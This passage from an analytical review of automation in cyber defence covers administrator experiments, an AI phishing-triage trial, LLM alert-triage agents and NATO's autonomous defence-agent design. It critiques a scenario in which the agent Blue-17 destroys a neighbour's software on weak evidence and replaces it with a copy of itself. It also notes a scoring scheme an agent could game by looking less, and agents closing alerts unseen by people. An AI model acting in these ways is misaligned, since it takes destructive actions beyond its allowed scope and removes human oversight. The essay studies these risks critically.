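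The expert system was simple. It looked up each alert in a table that listed known attacks and the actions that would resolve them. Emge was testing how much of the work the system should do, not how good the system was.

### The network, the attacks and the two interfaces

The test network had four workstations and six servers, including a web server, a mail server and a firewall. All were virtual machines, so they could be reset to the same state before each run. One workstation launched the attacks. Each run had four bursts of 7 to 25 attacks, with up to ten seconds between attacks and two to five minutes between bursts. The attacks were not disguised, and timing began with the alert, so the experiment measured how well people responded to attacks that software had already detected.

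The experiment randomly assigned nineteen volunteer administrators to use either a tablet (eleven people) or a desktop computer (eight). The desktop had separate windows for the status of the machines, the list of alerts, and the alerts that had been resolved. In another window, the user typed an alert's number and the script to deal with it. The tablet app showed a map of the network. When an alert needed a person, the app displayed it with a list of suitable actions and highlighted the one the expert system recommended. The desktop gave no recommendations, so the two groups differed in the advice they received as well as in the screen they used.

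Each session lasted about two hours and included ten minutes of training on the interface. The administrators then did four twenty-minute runs, one at each level, in random order. Emge measured the share of alerts resolved by either the person or the machine, and counted the actions administrators took beyond those needed to resolve the alerts. He treated these extra actions as a sign of situation awareness.

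### Results by level

| Level | Tablet: alerts resolved | Tablet: extra actions | Desktop: alerts resolved | Desktop: extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3%, leaving out one failed run | 21, by one person | 94.4% | 3, by one person |
| 5 | 96.4% | 3, by two people | 73.8% | 30, by five people |
| 6 | 68.5% | 6, by two people | 22.2% | 14, by three people |
| 8 | 67.0% | 1, by one person | 19.8% | 12, by two people |

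On the tablet, people could handle a quarter of the alerts with almost no loss. When they had to handle every alert, they fell behind after somewhere between 75 and 100 had arrived. Desktop users were already behind at just over 45. At level 5, a total of 73.8 per cent of alerts were resolved in the desktop condition. Because the expert system was assigned about 75 per cent of the alerts, the administrators resolved very few of those left to them.

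Emge compared the levels with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the results from two conditions together and calculates how likely such a separation would be if the conditions made no difference. On the tablet, levels 1 and 5 did not differ significantly (p = 0.38), and both did better than level 6 (p = 0.042 and 0.011) and level 8 (p = 0.022 and 0.003). On the desktop, level 1 also beat level 5 (p = 0.03), and level 5 beat levels 6 and 8 (p = 0.002 and 0.001). Levels 6 and 8 were indistinguishable on both devices. On the tablet they were the same condition, because the detection software never picked up an attack with an impact of 7 during those runs.

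He concluded that level 5 was best on the tablet, since it matched full automation and kept people involved. For the desktop, he suggested that level 4 might have suited people better, with roughly 15 per cent of the alerts, but he had not tested it. His conclusion that the best level depended on the interface seems sound, and the effect of the interface may be the most important result in the thesis. With no automatic responses, tablet users resolved 67 per cent of alerts and desktop users 20 per cent. An organisation that finds its staff too slow might get further by giving them better tools than by debating how much to automate.

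### What nineteen people can show

The large differences, such as 96 per cent against 67, are probably real, but the smaller ones are much less certain. Finding no significant difference between levels 1 and 5 on the tablet is weak evidence that they are equally good, because eleven people are too few to reveal a modest gap. The test also discards information by treating the results at each level as coming from different people, although the same administrators worked at several levels. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, to allow for the six comparisons made for each interface, leaves only the difference between levels 5 and 8 significant on the tablet.

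Some of the groups seem to have been smaller still. The p-value for level 1 against level 8 on the desktop is 0.01212, or 2/165, which the exact test gives when three results are all better than eight others. The value for level 1 against level 6 fits three results against six. So the desktop figure of 94.4 per cent at level 1 may come from only three runs.

The evidence about awareness is weaker than the evidence about speed. Extra actions measure awareness only indirectly, because someone who understands the network may see no reason to do more, while someone who is confused may try several things. A few people also account for most of the extra actions. One desktop user took 36 of the 59 on that interface. Without that person, level 5 still has the highest total, but it is only 12. The tablet results go against Emge's conclusion, with 21 extra actions at level 1, where people were supposed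 to be least engaged, and 3 at level 5. However, one person took all 21, so they do not show that full automation keeps people alert.

His observations during the experiment support his argument better. Administrators read papers and chatted during the level 1 runs. In one of those runs on the tablet, the expert system failed without the administrator noticing, and 67.5 per cent of the alerts went unresolved. This is an example of the out-of-the-loop problem in network defence, and it occurred after less than twenty minutes of monitoring. But the failure was an accident and affected only one administrator. To find out whether level 5 protects people from this problem, researchers would have to make the expert system fail on purpose at both levels and count how many administrators noticed.

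Emge also concluded that the tablet encouraged automation bias, because its users followed the recommendations quickly and did little else. But an experiment can detect automation bias only if some of the advice is wrong, and these recommendations came from a table of actions that worked, so following them was usually right.

Cooke (2019), in *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation*, measured awareness more directly, using a standard technique that asks people questions about the situation they are dealing with. The 172 participants, all psychology students, looked for intrusions with the help of a mock detection system. Cooke varied how readily the system raised alerts and whether it was 60, 80 or 95 per cent reliable, and found no differences in awareness or performance. A system that is 60 per cent reliable is unlikely to be as useful as one that is 95 per cent reliable,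 so the task or the measures were probably not sensitive enough to detect the difference. This result should therefore not count for much against the older findings.

### Security analysts and wrong advice from AI

Experiments with professional analysts are still rare. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes empirical work on how confidence signals affect analysts' decisions as scant, and some researchers use substitutes, such as the simulated analysts on which *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an AI assistant. Over-reliance was a central concern among the 25 security operations centre workers interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

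The best experiment so far is by Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the product tested, an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing. The participants were 167 outside security analysts, each of whom judged 25 real emails as malicious or not. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 received the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had arranged them.

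The agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. He relabelled some malicious emails as harmless, with a plausible explanation, and some harmless ones as malicious, and put one of each into every queue. He told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80 per cent of "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

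| The agent's verdict | Result measured | With the agent | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrong | Analysts missed the attack | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| "Malicious", wrong | Analysts called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |
| "Not malicious", right | Analysts agreed it was harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| "Malicious", right | Analysts caught the attack | 88% | 82% | 0.37 |

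The first row is consistent with the flight simulator results. Professionals missed an attack almost three times as often when a usually reliable agent had told them it was harmless. The second row gives no clear sign that they followed the agent when it wrongly flagged harmless emails. They also spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails than the control group did, so they were not just approving whatever the agent flagged. However, Bono had only five wrongly flagged emails, and people working alone misjudged them about half the time, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The whole queue took about the same time with and without the agent.

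The analysts had some reason to trust the agent, because they had been told, correctly, that 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. With 19 harmless emails in each queue, the gain in the third row means about four fewer false alarms per analyst, and the loss in the first row means about 0.29 more missed attacks. On those two rows alone, relying on the agent is better unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. In the trial it was four times as bad, because analysts earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless email. At the depot, where one stolen password could expose the fuel orders, it might be several hundred times as bad.

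The trial's headline figures describe a different way of working, in which the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and people see only the rest. Bono calculated these results by combining the agent's verdicts with the analysts' answers. Analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their F1 score would rise from 0.53 to 0.93. F1 combines the share of flagged emails that are malicious with the share of malicious emails that get flagged. These figures assume the agent makes no mistakes. If it were 80 per cent accurate, the F1 score would be 0.77 and the share of attacks caught would not change significantly. Most of the gain in speed comes from people having fewer emails to read, rather than from the agent's explanations helping them think.

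Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, looked at whether explanations can help. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, with AI recommendations throughout and four styles of explanation. Accuracy was 65 per cent when the screen showed only the AI's confidence (average time 18.4 seconds), 71 per cent with two or three sentences of reasoning (16.7 seconds), 78 per cent when it showed what would have changed the recommendation (21.2 seconds), and 82 per cent with a confidence bar that people could expand to read the reasoning (19.1 seconds).

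The written reasoning was the fastest to use, and novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. This fits the older account of automation bias, in which people stop checking when it takes effort. But Rajhans had no group working without AI and did not report how often people followed wrong recommendations, so we cannot tell from the study whether the AI helped overall. The study mainly suggests that screen design affects how carefully people check, just as Emge's two interfaces affected how much people could do.

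There is some evidence that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did work resembling their own jobs. Bono's trial is an exception, since it used professionals, realistic work and pay that depended on accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes more cautiously that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

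### When the person cannot keep up

Keeping people engaged may not be worthwhile if they are too slow to help. Desktop users may well have understood more of what was happening at level 5 than at level 1, but fewer alerts were resolved (74 per cent instead of 94). *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* accepts that full automation is often best for rigid tasks with a low risk of failure. Bono goes further and recommends that people stop reviewing the emails his agent has cleared, because they will probably agree with it.

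The strength of this objection depends on how often the machine fails. In Emge's one failed run, 32.5 per cent of alerts were resolved. Suppose every failure at level 1 is as bad as that one, and that an administrator at level 5 notices at once and loses nothing, which favours level 5. On the tablet, level 5 would then do better if the expert system failed in more than about 4 per cent of runs. On the desktop, the threshold would be a third of runs. With a clumsy interface and fairly reliable software, the objection is right, and engagement does more harm than good.

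This calculation counts every alert equally and considers only failures in which the software stops working, not those in which it works but takes the wrong action, such as cutting off the server that a convoy needs. Carvalho, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Command and Control Requirements for Moving-Target Defense*, accept that events in cyber defence can move faster than people can understand them. But they argue that command needs to give operators a clear picture as well as react quickly, because people generally know more than the machines about how a task fits into the wider situation. Their article proposes a design but does not test it. Still, an officer can supply knowledge of the wider situation without keeping pace with each alert, for instance by telling the software at midnight that a convoy leaves at four.

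Emge suggested that software might adjust the level of automation to the workload. People would then have real work during quiet periods, and the machine would take over when the workload surged. The officer would always have to know whether a person or the machine was responsible for each alert, which could be hard during an attack.

Simpler measures might help more. An alarm for when the expert system stops resolving alerts would probably have helped the administrator in the failed run more than giving them a quarter of the workload. For emails, people could check a sample of those the agent has cleared, without seeing its verdict. Analysts who worked without the agent missed only 17 per cent of the attacks it had wrongly classified as harmless, so independent checks could catch many of its mistakes. These analysts also flagged about a third of the harmless emails, so the sample would have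 to be small.

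## Machines that learn to read alerts

Emge's expert system looked up each alert in a table, so someone had already worked out what every alert meant. In a real security operations centre, analysts spend much of their time working that out, a task they call triage. They discard the false alerts and piece the others together into an account of what an attacker is doing. A machine that learned triage could save people a lot of work and still leave them every decision about the response.

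In *Can Cyber Operations Be Made Autonomous?*, Zhong, Yen and Liu (2020) drew on their own attempt to build such a machine. They observed that many parts of cyber defence already run automatically, but that people disagree about whether the next generation should be wholly autonomous. They concluded that it is more useful to ask how to make operations *more* autonomous and what research that would take.

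This is sensible but broad. Software that ranks alerts for an analyst and software that closes nine out of ten alerts before anyone reads them both make a centre more autonomous, but the analyst has far less control with the second.

An earlier report on a project for the US Army Research Office, *Computer-aided Human Centric Cyber Situation Awareness* (Liu, Jajodia and colleagues, 2016), lists four questions that analysts must answer during an attack: what has happened, what is the impact, why did it happen, and what should I do? Answers to the first three form the core of situation awareness. The last is a matter of command, though the report adds that answering it well depends greatly on situation awareness.

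### Recording analysts at work

Analysts are difficult to learn from because they dislike interruptions and the experienced ones often cannot explain how they work. Zhong, Yen and colleagues (2015) therefore built a tool that records the work as it happens, which they describe in *An Integrated Computer-Aided Cognitive Task Analysis Method for Tracing Cyber-Attack Analysis Processes*. When an analyst filters the firewall logs, searches for a term or selects a group of alerts, the tool stores the operation and the time. Analysts type in their own hypotheses, and the tool links each one to the data that prompted it. The result is a trace, a time-ordered list of operations of eleven kinds.

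Thirteen professional analysts and seventeen doctoral students each had up to an hour to investigate ten minutes of data from the VAST Challenge 2012, a public exercise about an attack on a network of roughly 5,000 computers. The data contained three attacks among 239 alerts and 115,524 firewall log entries.

One professional analyst first confirmed that computers inside the network were exchanging messages with outside machines over IRC, an old chat service that hijacked computers often use to receive commands. The analyst then filtered the logs for FTP, a common way to transfer files, and found only refused connections. Finally, the analyst filtered for SSH, an encrypted way to log in to another computer, found three successful connections, and concluded that the hijacked computers were using them to steal data.

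The group's later paper, *Automate Cybersecurity Data Triage by Leveraging Human Analysts' Cognitive Process* (Zhong, Yen and colleagues, 2016), extracted rules from such traces and combined them into a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of conditions and moves to another when a particular event occurs. A state machine based on the trace above might wait for IRC traffic from a computer, watch the same computer for refused file transfers, and report an attack once an SSH connection succeeds. Security teams already write such rules by hand, but the researchers thought extracting them from traces might cost orders of magnitude less.

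For a larger test, the group built state machines from 394 operations by 29 professional analysts, according to Penn State's *New tool could reduce security analysts' workloads by automating data triage*. They ran these on more than 23 million firewall entries and more than 35,000 alerts, collected over 48 hours on a network of 5,000 computers. Zhong, Yen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Experts' Experience*, report that this took minutes and describe the false positive rate as satisfactory. The exact rate matters because even 1 per cent of the alerts would be about 350 false alarms in two days.

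The speed is impressive, because no team could read that much data. It is less clear how much the state machines had learned. The 394 operations come to about 14 per analyst. The test data are also close in size to the full VAST exercise, and the 2015 experiment had used ten minutes of that exercise. If the traces came from those ten minutes, some of the analysts described as professionals were students. The state machines were also searching for more activity by the same attacker on the same network, so their results are weak evidence of how they would perform at the depot.

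A machine that learns from analysts' traces can also learn their mistakes. The 2015 paper describes an imaginary analyst, Alice, who notices signs of an attack on the name server and afterwards finds the IRC traffic. She reports the attack as a step towards the IRC traffic, although she has too little evidence that they are connected. Psychologists call this anchoring, relying too heavily on the first thing one finds. A rule extracted from Alice's trace could repeat her mistake whenever the two signs appeared together.

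Liu presented the state machines as a way to take over repetitive work and give analysts more time for previously unseen attacks. His group's interviews had also shown that fatigue and time pressure can substantially affect analysts. *Studying analysts' data triage operations in cyber defense situational analysis* (Zhong, Yen and colleagues, 2017) describes a more cautious use of the traces that the group also studied. Software finds the records of senior analysts that best fit a junior colleague's current problem, and the junior analyst still does the triage, using those records as an example.

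### How a language model investigates an alert

A state machine can follow only the paths its rules contain. By 2025, researchers were trying to overcome this limit with language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text. These models can read a log entry, write a database search and explain a conclusion in ordinary English. An agent is a language model with access to tools. The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next request.

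Suppose an alert shows a login to the depot stores clerk's account at 1.50 a.m. from an unfamiliar computer. The agent begins with the alert, which gives the account, the time, the computer's address and the rule that triggered it. It then considers whether the clerk is working late on a borrowed laptop, a technician is using the account for an upgrade, or someone has stolen the password.

Each explanation would leave different evidence. A thief might have guessed the password wrong a few times first and would probably look at more than the clerk's usual records. The agent therefore searches for failed logins in the previous hour, other accounts used from the same computer, and anything the clerk's account did on the backup store. It then gives a verdict with its reasons and either closes the alert or escalates it to a person for a closer look.

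Some designs divide this work among several agents. In *CORTEX* (2025), one agent chooses the line of investigation, others query the logs and outside reports on known threats, and another weighs the evidence and explains the decision. Commercial products do similar work. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, the vendor's own account, describes models that judge each alert true or false and give a confidence score, and more recent training to make a model reason about the evidence as well.

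The agent's hardest judgement may be how to interpret a search that finds nothing. If it finds no sign of the clerk's account on the backup store, the account may never have been there, the store's logs may arrive an hour late, or the agent may have searched under the wrong name.

With invented numbers, suppose the agent starts with a 20 per cent chance that someone has stolen the password, and that the search comes back empty in 99 per cent of harmless cases. If the search would reveal a real intruder 95 per cent of the time, an empty result lowers the chance of theft to about 1 per cent:

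0.20 × 0.05 ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 0.012

If the search would reveal a real intruder only half the time, the chance of missing one rises from 0.05 to 0.50, and the chance of theft is still about 11 per cent after the search finds nothing. An officer might reasonably close the alert at 1 per cent, but it would be reckless to do so at 11. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs an estimate of how likely its search was to reveal an intruder.

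### How many attacks the agents miss

Language models classify alerts well when they receive the evidence along with the alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested four models on 50 real attacks and 50 harmless alerts. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught every attack and wrongly flagged four harmless alerts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did even better.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that this test pairs each alert with a selected recording of network traffic, so the models do not have to decide what to look for. In their own test, an agent receives only the alert and has to search the logs itself. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, and sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, using the same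 model and log access for each. The simplest made a few searches and then decided. The others searched repeatedly, took a majority vote among several investigations, or checked their own conclusions.

All five agents missed at least 40 per cent of the attack alerts. Much of the problem arose when searches returned nothing, and four of the five then dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. Telling an agent to check its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132. The agents also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, although a mistaken closure may never be discovered.

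The researchers then designed a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. For the clerk's login, one agent would decide what evidence it needed and a second would run the searches. The first would then commit to a decision, such as closing the alert. A third agent, working separately, would look for faults in the first agent's reasoning, such as a failure to check whether the backup store's logs were up to date. A fourth would judge the dispute and could order more searches. It requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating one.

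AIDA missed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts. The agent acting as judge corrected 31 wrong decisions without reversing a correct one. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, did nearly as well in the same arrangement, which suggests the arrangement mattered more than the model.

The composition of the sample makes these results harder to interpret. Two detection rules, both about a web server rejecting faulty requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would therefore have beaten AIDA:

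| Method | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | F1 score | Alerts sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five common approaches | 91 to 158 | 0.371 to 0.744 | 8.5% to 14.0% |
| AIDA | 7 | 0.958 | 18.4% |
| Filter on two detection rules | 5 | 0.989 | 17.6% |

Nobody could have chosen this filter without seeing the answers, and it might do very badly on another network. But a high score on this sample does not require much understanding of the attack. Nearly all the attack alerts came from the attacker scanning a website for weaknesses, and only two came from the much more serious stage when the attacker gained extra privileges on a machine. An agent could miss both and still catch 99 per cent of the attack alerts. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts, so it needs a test on an attack they had not seen.

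The failures of the five common approaches are probably more informative than AIDA's success. One faulty web request looks trivial, so an agent has to find the hundreds of others around it to recognise a scan. The agents could have found them but often closed the alert anyway. These were general research designs, so a commercial product might do better or worse.

Real attacks also make up 18 per cent of the sample, far more than in ordinary work, where Tsegai and colleagues describe their share as negligible. Their results imply that AIDA escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At the same rates, a centre with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, would send its analysts about 127, including nearly all of the real ones. That would help the analysts greatly, even with about twelve false alarms for every real attack, but the estimate does not cover how long they would spend on each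 alert.

Evidence of time saved can be weak. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a language-model agent caught every attack while fixed rules caught 75 per cent, and the average time per alert fell from 7.5 minutes to 6. But the test used only six invented alerts, so the whole improvement in detection came from one attack, and the times were simulated.

### Perception, understanding and projection

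The evidence for using machines is strongest for perception. Software can search 23 million log entries for a known pattern in minutes, which a person cannot do. Tests of language-model agents cover less of perception than they seem to, because each test starts with an alert, after another program has already noticed something. The tests therefore don't measure whether an agent would notice ransomware that works slowly enough to avoid setting off an alert.

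The results for understanding are mixed. Models judged almost all alerts correctly when someone else had selected the evidence, but missed many attacks when they had to find it themselves. The two tests used different alerts, so their scores are not exactly comparable. Still, the gap between them, together with the way agents treated empty searches, suggests that agents are better at interpreting evidence than at recognising when they do not have enough.

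Correctly judging whether an alert is true or false is also only a small part of understanding an incident. It partly establishes what happened, but not why it happened or what the impact is. At the depot, the impact depends on which server holds tomorrow's fuel orders and whether a convoy has already left. A score for separating true alerts from false ones does not measure whether an agent knows these things.

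Projection has the weakest support. The professional who went from IRC traffic to refused file transfers and then to SSH was anticipating the intruder's next move, and a state machine built from that trace would check for the same sequence. This kind of projection is limited because it works only while attackers keep to a familiar order. Tsegai and colleagues asked their agents to dismiss or escalate one alert at a time, so their scores don't measure forecasting. A better test would stop the recording halfway through an attack, ask the agent which machine the intruder would go to next, and compare its answer with what happened.

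### Whoever describes the situation

Even when a machine does only the triage and people appear to keep the decision, its description of events largely determines what they decide, because they have to rely on it. A duty officer will leave the depot's server running if the agent reports that a technician is upgrading the database, but will cut the server off if it reports ransomware.

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2018) come close to making this argument in *Retrieval of Relevant Historical Data Triage Operations in Security Operation Centers*. They say that operations centres had not adopted automatic responses, because of problems such as high false positive rates, and still relied on analysts and watch officers to decide what to do. But they also describe those decisions as the main output of a triage system that includes people. If that is right, automating most of the triage also automates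 much of what determines the response.

This objection is strongest for the alerts that an agent closes. When the agent closes the alert about the clerk's login, nobody telephones the clerk, suspends the account or checks the backups. The agent has in effect decided that the depot will not respond. The duty officer makes decisions only about the alerts that get through, and can at best review the rest afterwards. The most successful of the five common approaches would have closed 91 attack alerts in this way, while the organisation believed that people were making its decisions.

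Supporters of these systems can reply that an agent can show its evidence along with its verdict. Tsegai and colleagues chose language models partly because an analyst can read and overrule their written reasons. AIDA also keeps the evidence and each challenge in a record that its agents can add to but not delete from. This is an advantage over a score alone. For example, an officer may see that the case for closing the alert rests on a search of the backup store that found nothing. If the officer knows that the store's logs always arrive late, they can correct the mistake in seconds.

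An agent's explanation of its verdict helps only if someone checks it. In Bono's trial, many analysts accepted a verdict that an attack was harmless, even though a short explanation appeared beside it. The agent also chooses which evidence to show, so a useful display would include the searches that found nothing and the explanations the agent rejected, as well as the facts that support its conclusion. Even that display would not help with a closed alert unless someone went back to check it.

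Human analysts also shape their superiors' decisions, and Alice's report would have misled a watch officer as badly as a mistaken agent's. But ten analysts in a centre tend to overlook different things, whereas copies of one agent are likely to overlook the same thing every night. An intruder who discovers what the agent overlooks can exploit it repeatedly. Intruders also write some of what the agent reads, because the web addresses they request and the names they give their files end up in the logs.

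The depot could limit the damage by deciding which alerts the agent may close. It might let the agent close alerts about failed scans of the public website but require a person to see any alert that involves the fuel orders or their backups, however harmless it looks. The duty officer would get more false alarms, and someone would have to keep an accurate list of the machines that the fuel orders depend on.

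## NATO's design for a defensive agent that works alone

The duty officer at the depot can correct a triage agent because the officer, the agent and the servers share a working network. A fuel truck in the convoy also carries computers, but has no security analyst on board, and the enemy may be jamming its radio. In September 2016, the NATO research group IST-152 began designing software that could defend such a vehicle without help. Its members came from the US Army Research Laboratory, the French company Thales, and several European universities and institutes.

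*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) presents AICA as a reference architecture, a general plan of the parts that any autonomous cyber-defence agent would need. If NATO countries bought agents built to one plan, the agents would be more likely to work together.

### The battlefield case

The group wanted an agent that acts alone for three reasons. Specialists are scarce on a battlefield, where a vehicle's crew are busy with other tasks and a drone has no crew. Connections are poor because the enemy jams them or the unit keeps radio silence to avoid detection. And some attacks move faster than people can react.

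The second reason best justifies leaving people out. A person who can reach the vehicle may still be able to approve the slower parts of the response to a fast attack, but when nobody can reach it, even a slow attack has to be handled on board. Better screens and more analysts at headquarters would not help. Malware can also cause the isolation, since it may cut or fake a system's communications early in an attack.

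This argument covers only systems that lose contact. Theron, Kott and colleagues accept that limit in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018). They leave office systems and peacetime command systems to security operations centres, and reserve autonomous agents for weapons, communications, onboard machinery and command systems in combat.

Later claims are broader. Kott (2023) argues in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* that autonomous defenders must replace human-based defence as computerised systems multiply throughout society. The argument from isolation does not apply to a well-connected office, so there the conclusion has to rest on the shortage of specialists and the speed of attacks.

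The evidence for the battlefield case is also uneven. Kott and colleagues cite a US government audit which found that nearly all the major weapon programmes tested between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could endanger their missions. This supports the premise that malware will get in. The design only assumes that communications will be broken, and the case for an agent that works alone depends heavily on how long the outages last, because a truck that loses its radio for two minutes can often wait for advice but cannot wait for two days.

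### The five functions and the people they replace

*Sensing and identifying the state of the world* replaces the analyst who watches alerts and works out what they mean. The agent collects logs, network traffic and data on its own condition, and compares them with a world model, a description of how the vehicle's systems behave normally and under attack. The designers expect this to be feasible because most army systems have precisely defined operating limits.

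In one example from Kott and colleagues, malware enters a vehicle's management system during maintenance. The agent misses the infection, but it detects an unusual connection from that system to the computer that handles orders and reports, and marks both as suspect. Later it misses the malware taking over the radio. The agent therefore has only partial situation awareness, even in a scenario its designers wrote. Checking more often can expose the agent, because malware can detect many of its checks. An agent that needs to hide should therefore gather data only when it has to, although Kott and colleagues warn that this can cut it off from outside orders.

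*Planning and choosing actions* takes over projection, planning and deciding, which at the depot belong to the duty officer. The planner relies on two functions:

- *f*ₐ(*s*) gives the actions that are possible in state *s*
- *f*w(*s*, *a*) gives the states that might follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with their probabilities if it can estimate them.

Suppose the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed and the agent detects an unfamiliar radio transmission. The first function might list three choices: do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. The second might predict that a weapon will malfunction even if the agent shuts down the radio. The planner applies the two functions in turn to build a tree of possible futures. With ten possible actions at each step and three possible results of each, looking five steps ahead gives 30⁵, or about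 24 million, branches. The designers accept that the agent would have to ignore most of them.

A separate component, the action selector, then picks the plan whose predicted results best fit the agent's goals, such as protecting the crew, keeping data intact and completing the mission. Unlike IBM's cycle, the NATO design has a separate decision step, though software carries it out. In an emergency, the selector takes one of the first plans it receives instead of waiting for better ones. This saves time, but the agent then spends the least time comparing plans in combat, when switching off the wrong system could get someone killed.

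*Working with other agents* replaces operators' calls to colleagues and headquarters, which are part of what the military calls organising. An agent can ask for help when it cannot reach a conclusion, or propose a joint plan. If it warns a neighbour about a malicious service they both run, the neighbour may stop the service at once, finish its current work first, agree to stop it in return for a favour, or ignore the warning. Human units negotiate in much the same way, but a commander can normally settle the matter.

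*Carrying out actions* covers directing and monitoring. The agent has an administrator's powers, so it can remove software, change user accounts and plant fake files. It checks whether each action was completed and how it affected the vehicle. On a drone, the agent has to discover its own mistakes because there is nobody aboard to report them, as the clerks at the depot would if someone disconnected the wrong server.

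*Learning* takes the place of reviewing an incident and then rewriting the rules. The agent records episodes, each containing its actions, its observations and a score for the result. In a simplified example, an agent has taken two actions and needs a score of at least 0.75. It finds an old episode that began with the same two actions, continued with two more and scored 0.83, so it takes those next two actions. The example doesn't cover what the agent should do when no old episode matches exactly, which would be the usual situation.

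The scores are hard to get right. In one illustrative method, which the designers call unworkable, experts rate how strongly each observation suggests enemy activity, and the total counts as a penalty. An agent trained this way could reduce its penalty by looking for the enemy less often.

### A drone that cannot report an attack

The group's chapter in the book edited by Jajodia and colleagues follows an agent on one of several surveillance drones flying over a city. The attackers have found a previously unknown flaw in the part of the drones' communications module that lets new drones join the formation. They set up a ground station that poses as a new drone and connects to one of the drones when they arrive.

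The agent allows the connection because no known signature matches the attack. It then detects that the new connection behaves differently from earlier ones and that the drone's configuration has changed, although headquarters has sent no new settings. It runs a check on the drone's systems, finds that the communications module is compromised and isolates it from the other modules.

At this point the agent would alert headquarters, but it would have to use the compromised module, so it carries on alone. It has the module reset, raises the security level and switches off some functions, including the one that admits new drones. After a second check finds nothing else wrong, it records the attack's signature and sends it to headquarters and the other agents. People learn about the attack only after the response, which puts them after the loop.

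These steps are reasonable, and most would be easy to reverse. But the scenario assumes that drones sometimes lose contact and rejoin the group later, and one might be unable to return while admissions are switched off. A person who knew which drones were missing could take this into account, but the agent could do so only if its world model included the missing drones.

### Twenty-eight seconds without an answer

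*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes a scenario in which the agent, Blue-17, tries to ask. Blue-17 protects a military device such as an Android phone. The version in the NATO report includes a timeline with times that are only illustrative.

Blue-17 detects suspicious activity after 0.2 seconds and almost immediately asks its command node for instructions, but it gets no answer because the enemy is disrupting communications. At 3 seconds it asks two neighbouring agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23. At 10 seconds it stops waiting, and at 12 it blocks or redirects the malware's communications. Because it is not confident in its diagnosis, it moves the malware into a honeypot, a decoy system where it can watch what the malware does.

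At 23 seconds a reply arrives in Blue-23's name, but its digital signature is invalid. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 may be compromised. Five seconds later, Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software, then replaces it with a copy of itself.

The first half of the story is a good example of caution, because confining the malware does less damage than wiping the phone and keeps the evidence. But a person probably could not have taken part. Blue-17 waits less than three seconds for its command node before trying another contact, and less than twelve before acting. Another automated system could answer in that time, but an officer would barely have time to read the question. A longer wait might let the officer respond, but the malware would also have more time to act.

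The second half is more worrying, because an invalid signature is a reason to reject a message but only weak evidence about the health of the supposed sender. An enemy could have forged the reply, or interference could have damaged it on the way. If Blue-17 always reacted like this, an attacker could make it destroy healthy agents one by one by sending it bad messages in their names. SARA's designers had warned in 2001 about responses that an attacker can trigger. Blue-17 also breaks the same NATO report's rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides.

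Kott and colleagues set out a simpler procedure for a single agent dealing with headquarters. The agent asks, for example, whether to delete a suspicious program. If headquarters replies, the agent checks whether it can carry out the order, then either does so and reports the result or explains why it cannot. If there is no reply, the agent decides for itself. An enemy can therefore cut headquarters out of the decision by jamming communications.

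### Drift in agents that learn in the field

The designers admit that an agent may "break" the computer it defends, disable important software or delete important data. They argue that commanders must weigh this against the death and destruction the enemy may cause if the agent does nothing. That is the right comparison, but to make it commanders need an estimate of how often the agent would be wrong, which they cannot get from a design on paper.

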